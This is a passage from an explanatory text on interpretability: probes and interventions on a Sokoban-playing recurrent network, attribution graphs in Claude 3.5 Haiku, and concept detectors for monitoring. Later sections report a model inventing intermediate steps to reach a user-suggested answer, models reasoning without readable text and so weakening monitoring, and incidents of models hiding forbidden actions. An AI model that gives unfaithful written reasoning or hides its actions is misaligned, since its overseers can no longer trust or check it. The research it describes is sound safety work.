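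It is also unclear whether the full measure, Ψ, is better than its first term, which measures how well a summary predicts its own future. After adjusting for how predictable each system was, Rajpal and Goodman found that a higher first term was associated with lower error. Considered alone, a higher sum over individual units was also associated with lower error, although Ψ subtracts this sum. The sum was associated with higher error only when the first term was held fixed. The estimates assume normally distributed data and capture only linear relationships, and Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether causal emergence is necessary for generalisation.

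Because the recurrent weights never changed, the experiments don't show how training would alter a recurrent network's hidden state. Ψ also doesn't identify what the network has learned. In a network trained to count, Ψ might rise as the hidden state became more predictable from step to step, but a researcher would still need a probe and an intervention to find out whether the state held the number of items or the number of steps.

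## A complete case: plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Playing well therefore seems to require thinking several pushes ahead. Researchers have applied nearly all the tests described so far to one recurrent network that plays the game. They looked for the concept of a planned move, checking whether the network represents its moves before it makes them and whether it acts on that representation.

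### The game and the network

Each level has 8 by 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by reinforcement learning. It plays many levels, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. In the version that Bush and colleagues studied, the network gains one point for each box it pushes onto a target and ten for finishing the level, and loses 0.01 points per step. The training is "model-free", which means that, unlike AlphaZero, the network has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure.

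The network's state has the same layout as the board. Each of the three layers keeps a cell state with 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates each square's numbers by combining them with those of its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so distant squares can influence one another quickly. At every step in the game, the network runs through its three layers three times, making nine layer updates before it moves. Each run-through is called a tick, and the state carries over between ticks and between steps.

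After 250 million steps of training, the network solved 97.3% of unseen levels. It also solved more of the difficult levels when Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first few steps, which they call thinking steps. A network that plans could use this time to improve its plan, but a network that applies a long chain of rules of thumb could also benefit from the extra time, so the researchers looked inside the network. They count a network as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

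### Reading the plan from single squares

They guessed that two concepts, each defined for individual squares, would be useful for planning. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Both describe the agent's future actions and have five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

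The smallest probes take as input only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer. Each probe has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five classes, and uses the same weights for every square on the board. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. Most squares belong to the class "never", so the table gives macro F1, calculated from the class scores they report.

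| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Widening the probe from one square to nine roughly doubled its score when it read the raw board, but improved the score much less when it read the network's state. The network has evidently already combined the relevant information from the surrounding squares and stored the result at the square itself.

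However, the raw-board baseline for a single square is easy to beat, because such a probe can detect whether the square holds a wall, a box or a target but can't distinguish one empty square from another. A stricter baseline would run an untrained copy of the network, which also mixes information from neighbouring squares, on the trained network's games and probe the copy for the trained network's moves.

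Some alternative concepts did worse. The researchers trained probes on a layer's entire state to predict the network's action one to ten steps ahead. Although these probes had 10,240 weights, they only slightly outperformed probes trained on the raw board. The network's plan is apparently closer to a map with arrows on it, which shows where things will go but not when, than to a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right".

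### Watching the plan form

When the researchers drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was impossible because the box would have blocked a corridor the agent needed. Over the following ticks, the network replaced it with a longer route. The network could also revise its plan when the researchers added a wall across the planned route during a game. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, which it sometimes ignored.

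These are selected examples from levels designed to make plans easy to see. To measure the effect across many levels, Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose over the ticks for both concepts in all three layers. The board does not change during these steps, and the trained network always takes its top-scoring action, so the starting position already determines every later move. Since the rise can't come from new information, the network must be computing its route and putting the result into a form that a linear probe can read.

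A further experiment connects this process to behaviour. Each level had a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a quick point but seals the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps to do so when it was fourteen squares long. In the long corridors, the decoded path grew backward from the far end during the thinking steps. When it reached the entrance, the network's planned first push changed from one that moved the near box into the entrance to one that moved it out of the way. A general benefit from extra computation would not explain why the number of thinking steps needed depends on the length of the corridor.

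### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They made 200 levels where the choice is between paths for the agent and 200 where it is between routes for a box, with each set made from 25 designs in eight orientations.

The researchers intervened by adding the probe's weight vectors to the network's cell state. At every step, they added the vector for "never" at each square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction of that route, and stopped once the agent or the box had moved that way. A trial succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

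| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their results varied greatly. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 points, more than their average success rate. Some may have worked because almost any large disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid it. Five probes are too few to estimate this baseline precisely. The box result in layer 3 is more convincing because random vectors almost never produced it.

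The decoded plans after an intervention provide separate evidence. Arrows appeared along the rest of the long route, at squares the researchers had not edited, so the network had completed the plan itself. Arrows at the edited squares alone would not show this, because a probe would detect the vector added there. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction, the interventions succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's. The researchers suggest that the network plans the agent's path mainly by avoiding certain squares.

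Both types of level make the network play worse than usual. Without thinking steps, the network solved none of another 200 levels similar to those with the corridors. Adding a single arrow at the corridor entrance, or one that moved the near box aside, let it solve levels it otherwise failed, although the success rate depended on the layer. An edit that merely damaged the network would be unlikely to do this.

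A plan can be easiest to read in one layer and easiest to change in another. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC with nine layers and one tick per step, which makes it a more ordinary recurrent network. Probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate in its eighth layer than in its sixth, but interventions on a box's route worked much better in the sixth. The eighth layer may hold a copy of a decision the network has already made.

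### When the plans appear in training

The researchers saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes to measure how much the decoded plan improved during thinking steps, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the network could solve with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures rose together in all three layers, and the checkpoints where the plan improved most were also those where the network gained most from thinking steps.

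Matching curves are only supporting evidence. The labels also change between checkpoints, because each label describes that checkpoint's behaviour. An early network that wanders around is hard to predict whatever its state contains, and this alone would lower the early scores. Giving every checkpoint the same arrow to follow in the two-route levels would help show when the network began to use the concept.

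The benefit from thinking time is also an imperfect measure of planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC for two billion steps, much longer than Bush and colleagues did. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. After that it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned better rules of thumb for them. The benefit can therefore shrink because the network no longer needs the extra time, even if it still plans.

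### Pacing to gain time

The same network sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. They suspected that the network did this to gain time to plan.

If the cycles give the network extra time to compute, standing still should work just as well. When the researchers made the network stand still for the first six steps, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another test, when the network was about to begin a cycle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps. They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for walking. As that penalty shrank,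 these networks stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant.

The probes suggest that cycles tend to start when the network's plan is poor. At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan for the boxes had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at matched points in other episodes. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Part of this faster improvement may be because a poor plan has more room to improve, and a fairer comparison would match the steps by plan quality as well as by time. The behavioural experiments do not have this weakness. Together with the low starting score, they make deliberate delay the best explanation for most of the cycles.

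A probe for whether the network was currently in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes. So the network can behave in a way that suits an unfinished plan without any clear linear representation of being in a cycle.

### A harder test of the probes

Taufeeque and colleagues thought that 200 handmade levels were too gentle a test of whether plans cause actions. They drew their test cases from 1,000 standard levels instead, and tried to make the network take moves that it had not chosen. In their network, adding a fixed amount of the probe's vector led to random actions, so they used the smallest change that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

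h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

Here p is the probe's weight vector. If the state is [1, 3], p is [2, 0] and α is 6, the probe's score is 2 and has to rise by 4. Dividing this rise by |p|², which is also 4, gives 1, so 1 × p is added to the state. The new state is [3, 3] and its score is 6. If the score had already been above 6, the state would not have changed.

Edits with the probe for box directions produced the intended move in 49.3% of trials. The success rate was 82.5% when a moment counted as a success if edits could induce any of the alternative moves. For the agent's own direction, the two rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%, although Bush and colleagues had steered the agent's route in up to 98.8% of trials.

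The two studies edited different networks and measured different things. In the handmade levels, the edits covered a whole route, continued over many steps, and had to shift the agent's choice between two workable options. In the standard levels, an edit had to override the network's next move, often while the agent was pushing a box and its path depended on the box's. Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the network usually found and followed a better plan once they stopped editing. The high success rates therefore show that the plan matters when the agent has two workable routes, but not that the same vectors control its movement in general.

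### Plans in the channels themselves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they didn't need a probe to read plans from the network in the 2024 study. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers followed across all the squares. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that some activate wherever a box will move right, others wherever a box will move down, and others wherever the agent will move up. They call these path channels.

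The researchers labelled 59 channels as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 for combinations of directions. Of the other 37, some represent the next action or the positions of targets, and 21 have no clear meaning. To test the labels, the researchers deleted what a group of channels had carried over from earlier computation but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to there being more path channels.

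Many path channels duplicate one another, partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, while long-term channels are better at predicting later ones. This lets the network store two directions for the same square, which a single map of arrows could not do. If one box must move right through a square and another must later move down through it, the short-term channel holds "right" and the long-term channel holds "down". After the first push, "down" moves into the short-term channel.

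#### How the weights extend a route

Because the plan lies in individual channels, the researchers could look up the weights that connect them. Imagine a row of six squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The box must leave squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the right. In simplified form, the network finds this route as follows:

1. The weights that read the board activate the "box right" channel next to the important objects, at square 1 because of the box and at square 5 because of the target.
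2. At the next update, one set of weights copies activity a square to the right, from 1 to 2, and another copies it a square to the left, from 5 to 4.
3. After a further update, the two ends meet at square 3 and the route is complete.
4. Negative contributions from boxes, targets and walls stop the activity from spreading too far.

Other weights pass activity between directions, for example from "box right" to "box down", which lets a route turn a corner. These weights are weaker than the ones that extend a route in a straight line, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

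The same connections can remove a bad route. When a path runs into a wall, the channel becomes negative there, and the weights that would have extended the path carry the negative value back along it, which allows an alternative to form. To check this, the researchers forced the negative values at the wall in one large level to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same kind of edit preserved the neighbouring part of the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

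If two routes remain, short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the square where the routes divide, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between "box down" and "box right", both routes stayed active. The chosen box route then passes to the agent-movement channels, which add the agent's walk to the box. Other channels pick out the next move, and the output layer reads it from them.

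#### What the weights add to the probes

Bush and colleagues had inferred from pictures of decoded plans that the network searches from both ends. The 2024 study found strong evidence of a plan, but no separate representations of competing plans and no sign of how the network chose between them. Examining the weights resolves much of this disagreement. Competing routes are superimposed in the same set of channels, and the network chooses between them through suppression, without storing a separate score for each complete plan.

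The weights also allow predictions that a probe does not. If each update extends a route by about one square, the network should favour whichever route connects first, which will usually be the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, starting the network with both routes partly drawn. When each route was two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore has no direct preference for short routes in this situation.

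Another prediction concerns large boards, where the network's activity fades as a route gets longer because training included only small levels. The researchers multiplied the weights that carry information between hidden states by 1.2. They also replaced the output layer, which accepts only one board size, with a small probe. The network could then solve winding levels up to 25 squares wide, whereas it had previously failed above 15. With a larger factor, plans could get stuck in loops.

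Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a predictive representation and not a causal one, because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They support this with interventions on single moves in 10,000 situations:

| Edited representation | Success in changing the move |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
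| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

This criticism is fair for the agent's movements but overstated for boxes, where the margins of error, 2.1 and 2.5 points, are large enough for the two ranges to overlap. A probe that changes the move in more than 80% of situations captures something causal, even if it includes some irrelevant channels. Editing the channels that hold the next action succeeded in about 99% of cases, but those channels are so close to the output that this result is weak evidence about planning.

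Bush and colleagues read and edited the cell state, while *Path Channels* concentrates on the hidden state that each layer passes on. In the network studied in *Path Channels*, replacing the previous cell state with its average lowered the share of levels solved by about 21%, but doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any. Bush and colleagues could redirect their own network's behaviour by editing the cell state, so the relative importance of the two states may differ between networks.

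Weights can also date the mechanism without relying on behaviour. The researchers measured how strongly each direction channel supports itself and how strongly it affects the others:

score = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The score went from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, which the paper describes as a rapid transition. But the score is 1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small both are, so values of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same result as 0.5 and −0.2. The transition therefore marks when the connections acquired the right signs, and their strength kept growing for the rest of training.

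### The four claims

There is strong evidence that future box pushes and the agent's future path can be read from the network, despite the weak baseline for single squares. The interventions and the weights leave little doubt that the network uses the box plans. Whether it uses the planned agent path depends more on the situation, since the agent-movement channels matter mainly when the agent is not pushing a box.

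Abstraction has received the least attention. One set of probe weights works at every square, but this is partly because the network itself applies the same weights at every square. The probes also gave sensible plans in levels with extra boxes or without an agent, but the evidence consists of examples, not scores on held-out conditions. Because the network has separate short-term and long-term channels, it may store "a box will go right from here" in different channels depending on when the push will happen. A further test could train a probe only on pushes due within ten steps and check whether it misses pushes due in thirty, as it might.

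The evidence supports explanations for some of the network's individual decisions. In the level with two partly drawn routes, the network took the longer route because that route reached the target with more activity, and changing the starting state changed the choice. But Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides to leave one box and work on another, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

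They also describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and compare the activity in the path channels to an estimate of value. The comparison is loose because the activity does not account for the penalty for each step. The evidence that the network has a mechanism for building and selecting routes is much stronger than the evidence that it separately represents its goal.

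### Why this case was favourable

The board-shaped state made the researchers' work much easier. They knew which 32 numbers to read for each square, and could place an arrow on the board as easily as they could read one. In a network with an unstructured list of 2,000 numbers, they wouldn't know in advance which numbers belonged to which square. Bush and colleagues found similar concepts in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but its layers also kept the shape of the board. Within the DRC family, *Path Channels* reports the same kinds of channel and extension weights in four more networks trained from different random starts.

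The rules of Sokoban also made the concepts easy to guess. Boxes and targets are obvious endpoints for a route, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and the plan can extend to the end of the level. The handmade levels reduced a complicated choice to one between two routes.

Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, lacks some of these advantages. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on the game and found little evidence of the agent-approach concept that had worked in Sokoban. They had more success with a version limited to the next 16 steps, but could not tell whether single squares encoded only that the agent would come there soon or whether groups of squares also encoded its direction. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, so the network's plans probably have no fixed length, and a 16-step limit only approximates them. The researchers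 chose this concept after others had failed and report no interventions for it, so the result is suggestive but does not yet show that the network uses the concept.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) made it clearer how much depends on guessing the right concept. Du and Chung, who had also worked on the original study in Chung's case, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. The agents had no access to the web or to the earlier findings, which the researchers had divided into 11 parts. In Station, a research environment that encourages agents to persist with a line of work, they recovered an average of 8.33 parts. They did best on the probing results and less well on interventions and on how plans form, and they did not discover that the network plans from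 both ends. The 2025 paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, so some of the success could be recall.

Other AI research systems, given the same time for experiments, recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, and almost none of those about interventions or how plans form. Du and Chung conclude from these systems' records that an early choice of unsuitable concepts to probe for held back everything the systems tried afterwards.

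## Using concept detection to explain the conclusions of large AI systems

The best-supported explanations of the Sokoban network concern single decisions, such as why it pushed a box along one route and not another. People want the same kind of explanation from large language models. They want to know why a model refused a request, recommended a treatment or got a date wrong. Finding a relevant concept somewhere in the model doesn't answer such a question. The concept explains a particular answer only if it meets four conditions:

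1. It was active on this input. A model can have a concept of Texas that plays no part in its answer to a question about Peru.
2. It was active before the answer. Once a model has written "Austin", its later states will probably represent Texas however it arrived at the word.
3. It fed the answer. The transformers that counted objects in images held a perfectly readable count in places that had no effect on the output.
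4. Changing it changes the answer as the concept predicts. Replacing Texas with California should produce "Sacramento", and not just any word other than "Austin".

A real cause of an answer can fail the fourth condition. A language model gives every candidate word a score and favours the highest. Suppose "Austin" gets 3 points from a representation of Texas and 2 from a memorised link with Dallas, and the next-best word has 1 point. Deleting either contribution leaves "Austin" with the highest score, so the answer does not change, even though both contributed to it. If the next-best word had 4 points instead, deleting either contribution would change the answer. Researchers should therefore measure how much the scores change as well as whether the answer does.

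### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known worked example. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer made by Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It may first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and then find the capital, or it may have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

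Single neurons are little help in explaining a model's conclusions, because most of them take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, which swaps the neurons for 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, as in a sparse dictionary, but these features learn to reproduce what the neurons compute, so a researcher can trace how one feature raises or lowers the activity of another. Tracing these effects for a single prompt produces an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features and the links are their effects on one another. The researchers removed the weak links and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

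In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Those features and the Texas features together activate features that promote the word "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

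The swap is the strongest evidence because it produced one specific answer that the prompt gave no reason to expect. The suppression tests are weaker evidence because the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their original activity instead of switching them off. This pushes the model away from Texas, which may have a larger effect than removing Texas would. Some of the internal changes also had to agree with the graph because the technique fixes activity in the earlier layers, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

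Texas meets all four conditions but is only part of the explanation. The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model reasoned in two steps and also used a memorised association. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they examined, including the one about Michael Jordan's sport.

The account leaves out much more than the shortcut. The replacement model does not match Claude exactly, and the terms added to correct the difference are uninterpreted. It also copies the attention pattern, which determines the earlier words that each position draws on, from the original run, so the graph can show what "Dallas" contributed but not why the model attended to that word. Grouping features also hides detail. For example, one of the Texas features responds to the state's law and government, which has little to do with this question. The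 researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

A partial account can still explain a mistake. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features indicating that it can't answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar people or things suppress them. In one case, the model invented a paper by a real researcher. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that the researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model hadn't learned any of the researcher's papers. This explanation suggests repairing how the model determines whether it has the information to answer, since training it on more facts about other researchers wouldn't correct the fault.

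### Why large transformers are harder to read

With a counting GRU, the researcher knows to look at the hidden state at the trigger. A transformer has a separate list of numbers for every token at every layer, and its computation at later tokens can use the lists from earlier ones. A 32-layer model reading a 1,000-token document produces 32,000 lists, and the concept that mattered may be in very few of them. It may even be in none, since a transformer can recompute a value such as a count whenever it needs it.

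Changing a model's internal features may affect its output only if the change is made at the right token. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated "green" at different tokens, but the edit affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. A researcher who intervened just before the rhyme would have concluded that the model had no plan. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their features failed to capture it.

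The number of concepts is another difficulty. Bush and colleagues needed two for Sokoban, whereas the replacement model has 30 million features. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of looking relevant to an answer by accident, about 30 would. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit those effects. They could still choose the most interpretable prompts, and they acknowledge that their examples are a biased sample.

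Correct labels are also scarce. A researcher studying a Sokoban-playing network can let the game finish and see where each box went, but no such record exists for "the model believes this user is an expert" or "the model is trying to please". Researchers can ask the model, but they are looking inside it partly because its answers may be unreliable. They can also train a model to have a known goal or insert a known concept into its state, which provides a correct answer but makes the case artificial.

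### Large models that are recurrent, and reasoning that nobody can read

Several designs for large models bring back some kind of recurrent state. State-space models, such as Mamba, carry a state of fixed size from token to token, so any information they retain from a long document must be in that state. Hybrid models add a transformer's attention, which gives them a second way to access earlier tokens, so the state need not contain everything they retain. Looped-depth models send each token through the same block of layers several times, and each pass resembles a tick in the Sokoban network. Latent-reasoning models feed an internal state back in as the next input at points where an ordinary language model would feed back a word it had generated.

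The tests for small recurrent networks also suit these designs. *Refit the Probe* already decoded parity from Mamba, and the control that uses another sequence's labels works unchanged on a larger state. In a looped-depth model, a researcher could train a probe after each pass and see whether the decoded answer improves, as the decoded plan did during Sokoban's thinking steps. The researcher should also test each probe on the other passes, in case the model encodes the answer differently from one pass to the next. Explaining why a large model reached a medical diagnosis is much harder than decoding parity from Mamba, because parity has a known correct value at every step.

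Latent reasoning can remove text that people would otherwise use to oversee a model. In an ordinary transformer, information can move up through the layers but can return to the bottom only through a token the model writes. A chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers must therefore pass through text that people can read. A model that reasons latently feeds its internal state back, so it can continue the chain without writing anything.

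Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text is an imperfect record of how it reached its conclusion. When a user suggested an answer to a problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from that answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. The written steps looked like a calculation, and only the attribution graph showed that the model had started from the suggested answer.

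Models can also solve harder problems without written working than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes or so. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve without written working would take an estimated six minutes or so. A 40-minute problem has many intermediate results, and the answer may depend on each of them without it appearing in any text, like Texas in the Dallas example.

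AISI had expected this kind of change. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduced a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, described ways oversight could get worse. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Monitoring usually means that one AI system reviews the actions and written reasoning of another (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so it works less well when less of the reasoning is written down.

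The day after AISI published those results, Anthropic's interpretability team cited the same trend as a reason to change its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting a model's internal activity have become more urgent. The team had mainly sought a complete account of how networks work, but it now gives more attention to work that could help with safety soon, including investigations of incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model represented when it acted, which the four conditions are meant to determine.

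### Detecting hundreds of concepts

To monitor AI systems through their internal activity, researchers need to find concepts quickly. A group from MIT, the University of California San Diego and the University of Pennsylvania published a method for this in *Science* in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers looked for 512 concepts in five groups: fears, kinds of expert, moods, preferences for places, and personas. For each concept, they used about 100 prompts that involved it and 100 that did not.

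The method uses a recursive feature machine (RFM), which learns a concept from labelled states in rounds. It first fits a flexible, non-linear predictor f that takes a state h and estimates whether the concept is present. It then calculates how sensitive the prediction is to each number in the state. These sensitivities form a list, the gradient g(h), and the machine combines the gradients from all n states into a table:

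M = (1/n) · [g(h₁)g(h₁)ᵀ + … + g(h_n)g(h_n)ᵀ]

In the next round, it fits a new predictor that gives more weight to the directions that M marks as important. After several rounds, it uses the main direction of M (its top eigenvector) as the direction for the concept.

Multiplying each gradient by itself before averaging stops opposite gradients from cancelling. For example, a concept might be present when the state lies in the middle of a line and absent at both ends. The gradient might then be [2, 1] on one side and [−2, −1] on the other. These average to zero, which hides the direction that matters. Multiplying either gradient by itself gives the same table, with rows [4, 2] and [2, 1], whose main direction is [2, 1]. The machine can therefore find the line along which the concept varies, even though no single threshold on that line separates states where the concept is present from states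 where it is absent.

An earlier version of the study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), compared readings of internal activity with the judgement of models that read the same text. The table gives its F1 scores for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The first two rows use the best of several readings, which inflates the scores in both.

| Method | Harmful requests | Toxic messages | Untruthful answers |
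|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reading that uses an RFM | 0.850 | 0.751 | 0.909 |
| Internal reading with ordinary regression only | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.907 |
| The same Llama model, asked directly | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

The internal readings detected harmful requests far better than direct questions did, toxic messages clearly better, and untruthful answers only slightly better. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on the untruthful answers, because earlier OpenAI models had written many of them. The recursive machine contributed little to these scores. Across the three models and three tasks, the best reading that used a recursive machine never beat the best ordinary regression by more than about 0.04.

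The preprint concludes that models "know more than they tell". The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the internal readings were trained on labelled examples, which also contain information about where each dataset draws the line between harmful and harmless. A model that answers a question directly doesn't get this information. ToxicChat-T5-Large, a text classifier trained for the toxicity task, scored 0.772 on it without access to Llama's internal activity, slightly more than the best internal reading. Part of the readings' advantage over direct questions therefore probably comes from training on labels.

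These scores also measure how well a detector recognises properties of text. Detecting untruthful answers is useful for monitoring a model but does not explain why the model produced them. UC San Diego reports that the researchers could not test the method on closed commercial models such as Claude. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside investigators often lack.

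#### Why a detector may point the wrong way

According to the preprint, the direction that best detects a concept may differ from the one that changes it. Suppose a model represents two English sentences as [0, 0] and [4, 0], and their Chinese translations as [3, 1] and [7, 1]. The second number separates the languages perfectly, so a detector will use the direction [0, 1]. But translating a sentence means adding [3, 1], which mostly changes the first number. Adding [0, 1] to the first English sentence's representation gives [0, 1], which represents neither Chinese sentence.

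Conversely, the translation direction is a poor detector. The scores along [3, 1] are 0 and 12 for English and 10 and 22 for Chinese, so no threshold separates the languages. A failed edit along a detector's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. The preprint reports that directions found by classification often work for both detection and editing in practice, and that the reason is an open question.

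### A model trained to answer questions about another model

Both methods so far require a researcher to choose which concepts to look for, or to interpret them afterwards. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an AI system to do more of this work. The user asks a question in ordinary language about a model's reasoning or what it will do, and the system answers using the model's internal activity.

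It has two parts. An encoder reads the activity a at one layer, reduces it to a few active concepts, and turns those back into numbers:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

W_enc scores how strongly each concept is present, TopK sets all but the k highest scores to zero, and W_emb converts the result into input for the second part, the decoder. The decoder is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights, and it receives a′ and the question. Because the encoder does not receive the question, it has to select concepts useful for many questions. A researcher can trace the decoder's answers to a short list of concepts because the decoder does not receive the original activity.

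Huang and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, reading 4,096 numbers per token from a middle layer. The encoder had 32,768 concepts, of which 16 could be active for each token. To train the encoder and decoder without labels, the researchers cut web texts into passages of 48 tokens. Llama read the first 32 tokens, the encoder read Llama's activity on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicted the last 16. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used. A correction that nudges unused concepts towards current activity kept more than 90% of the concepts in use.

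A second stage of training taught the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. To get labels, the researchers used dialogues in which Llama's answers to several questions implied the same assumption. They trained the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. With enough training, it was about as accurate as LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads the full activity and isn't limited to 16 concepts.

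#### Secret hints and inserted concepts

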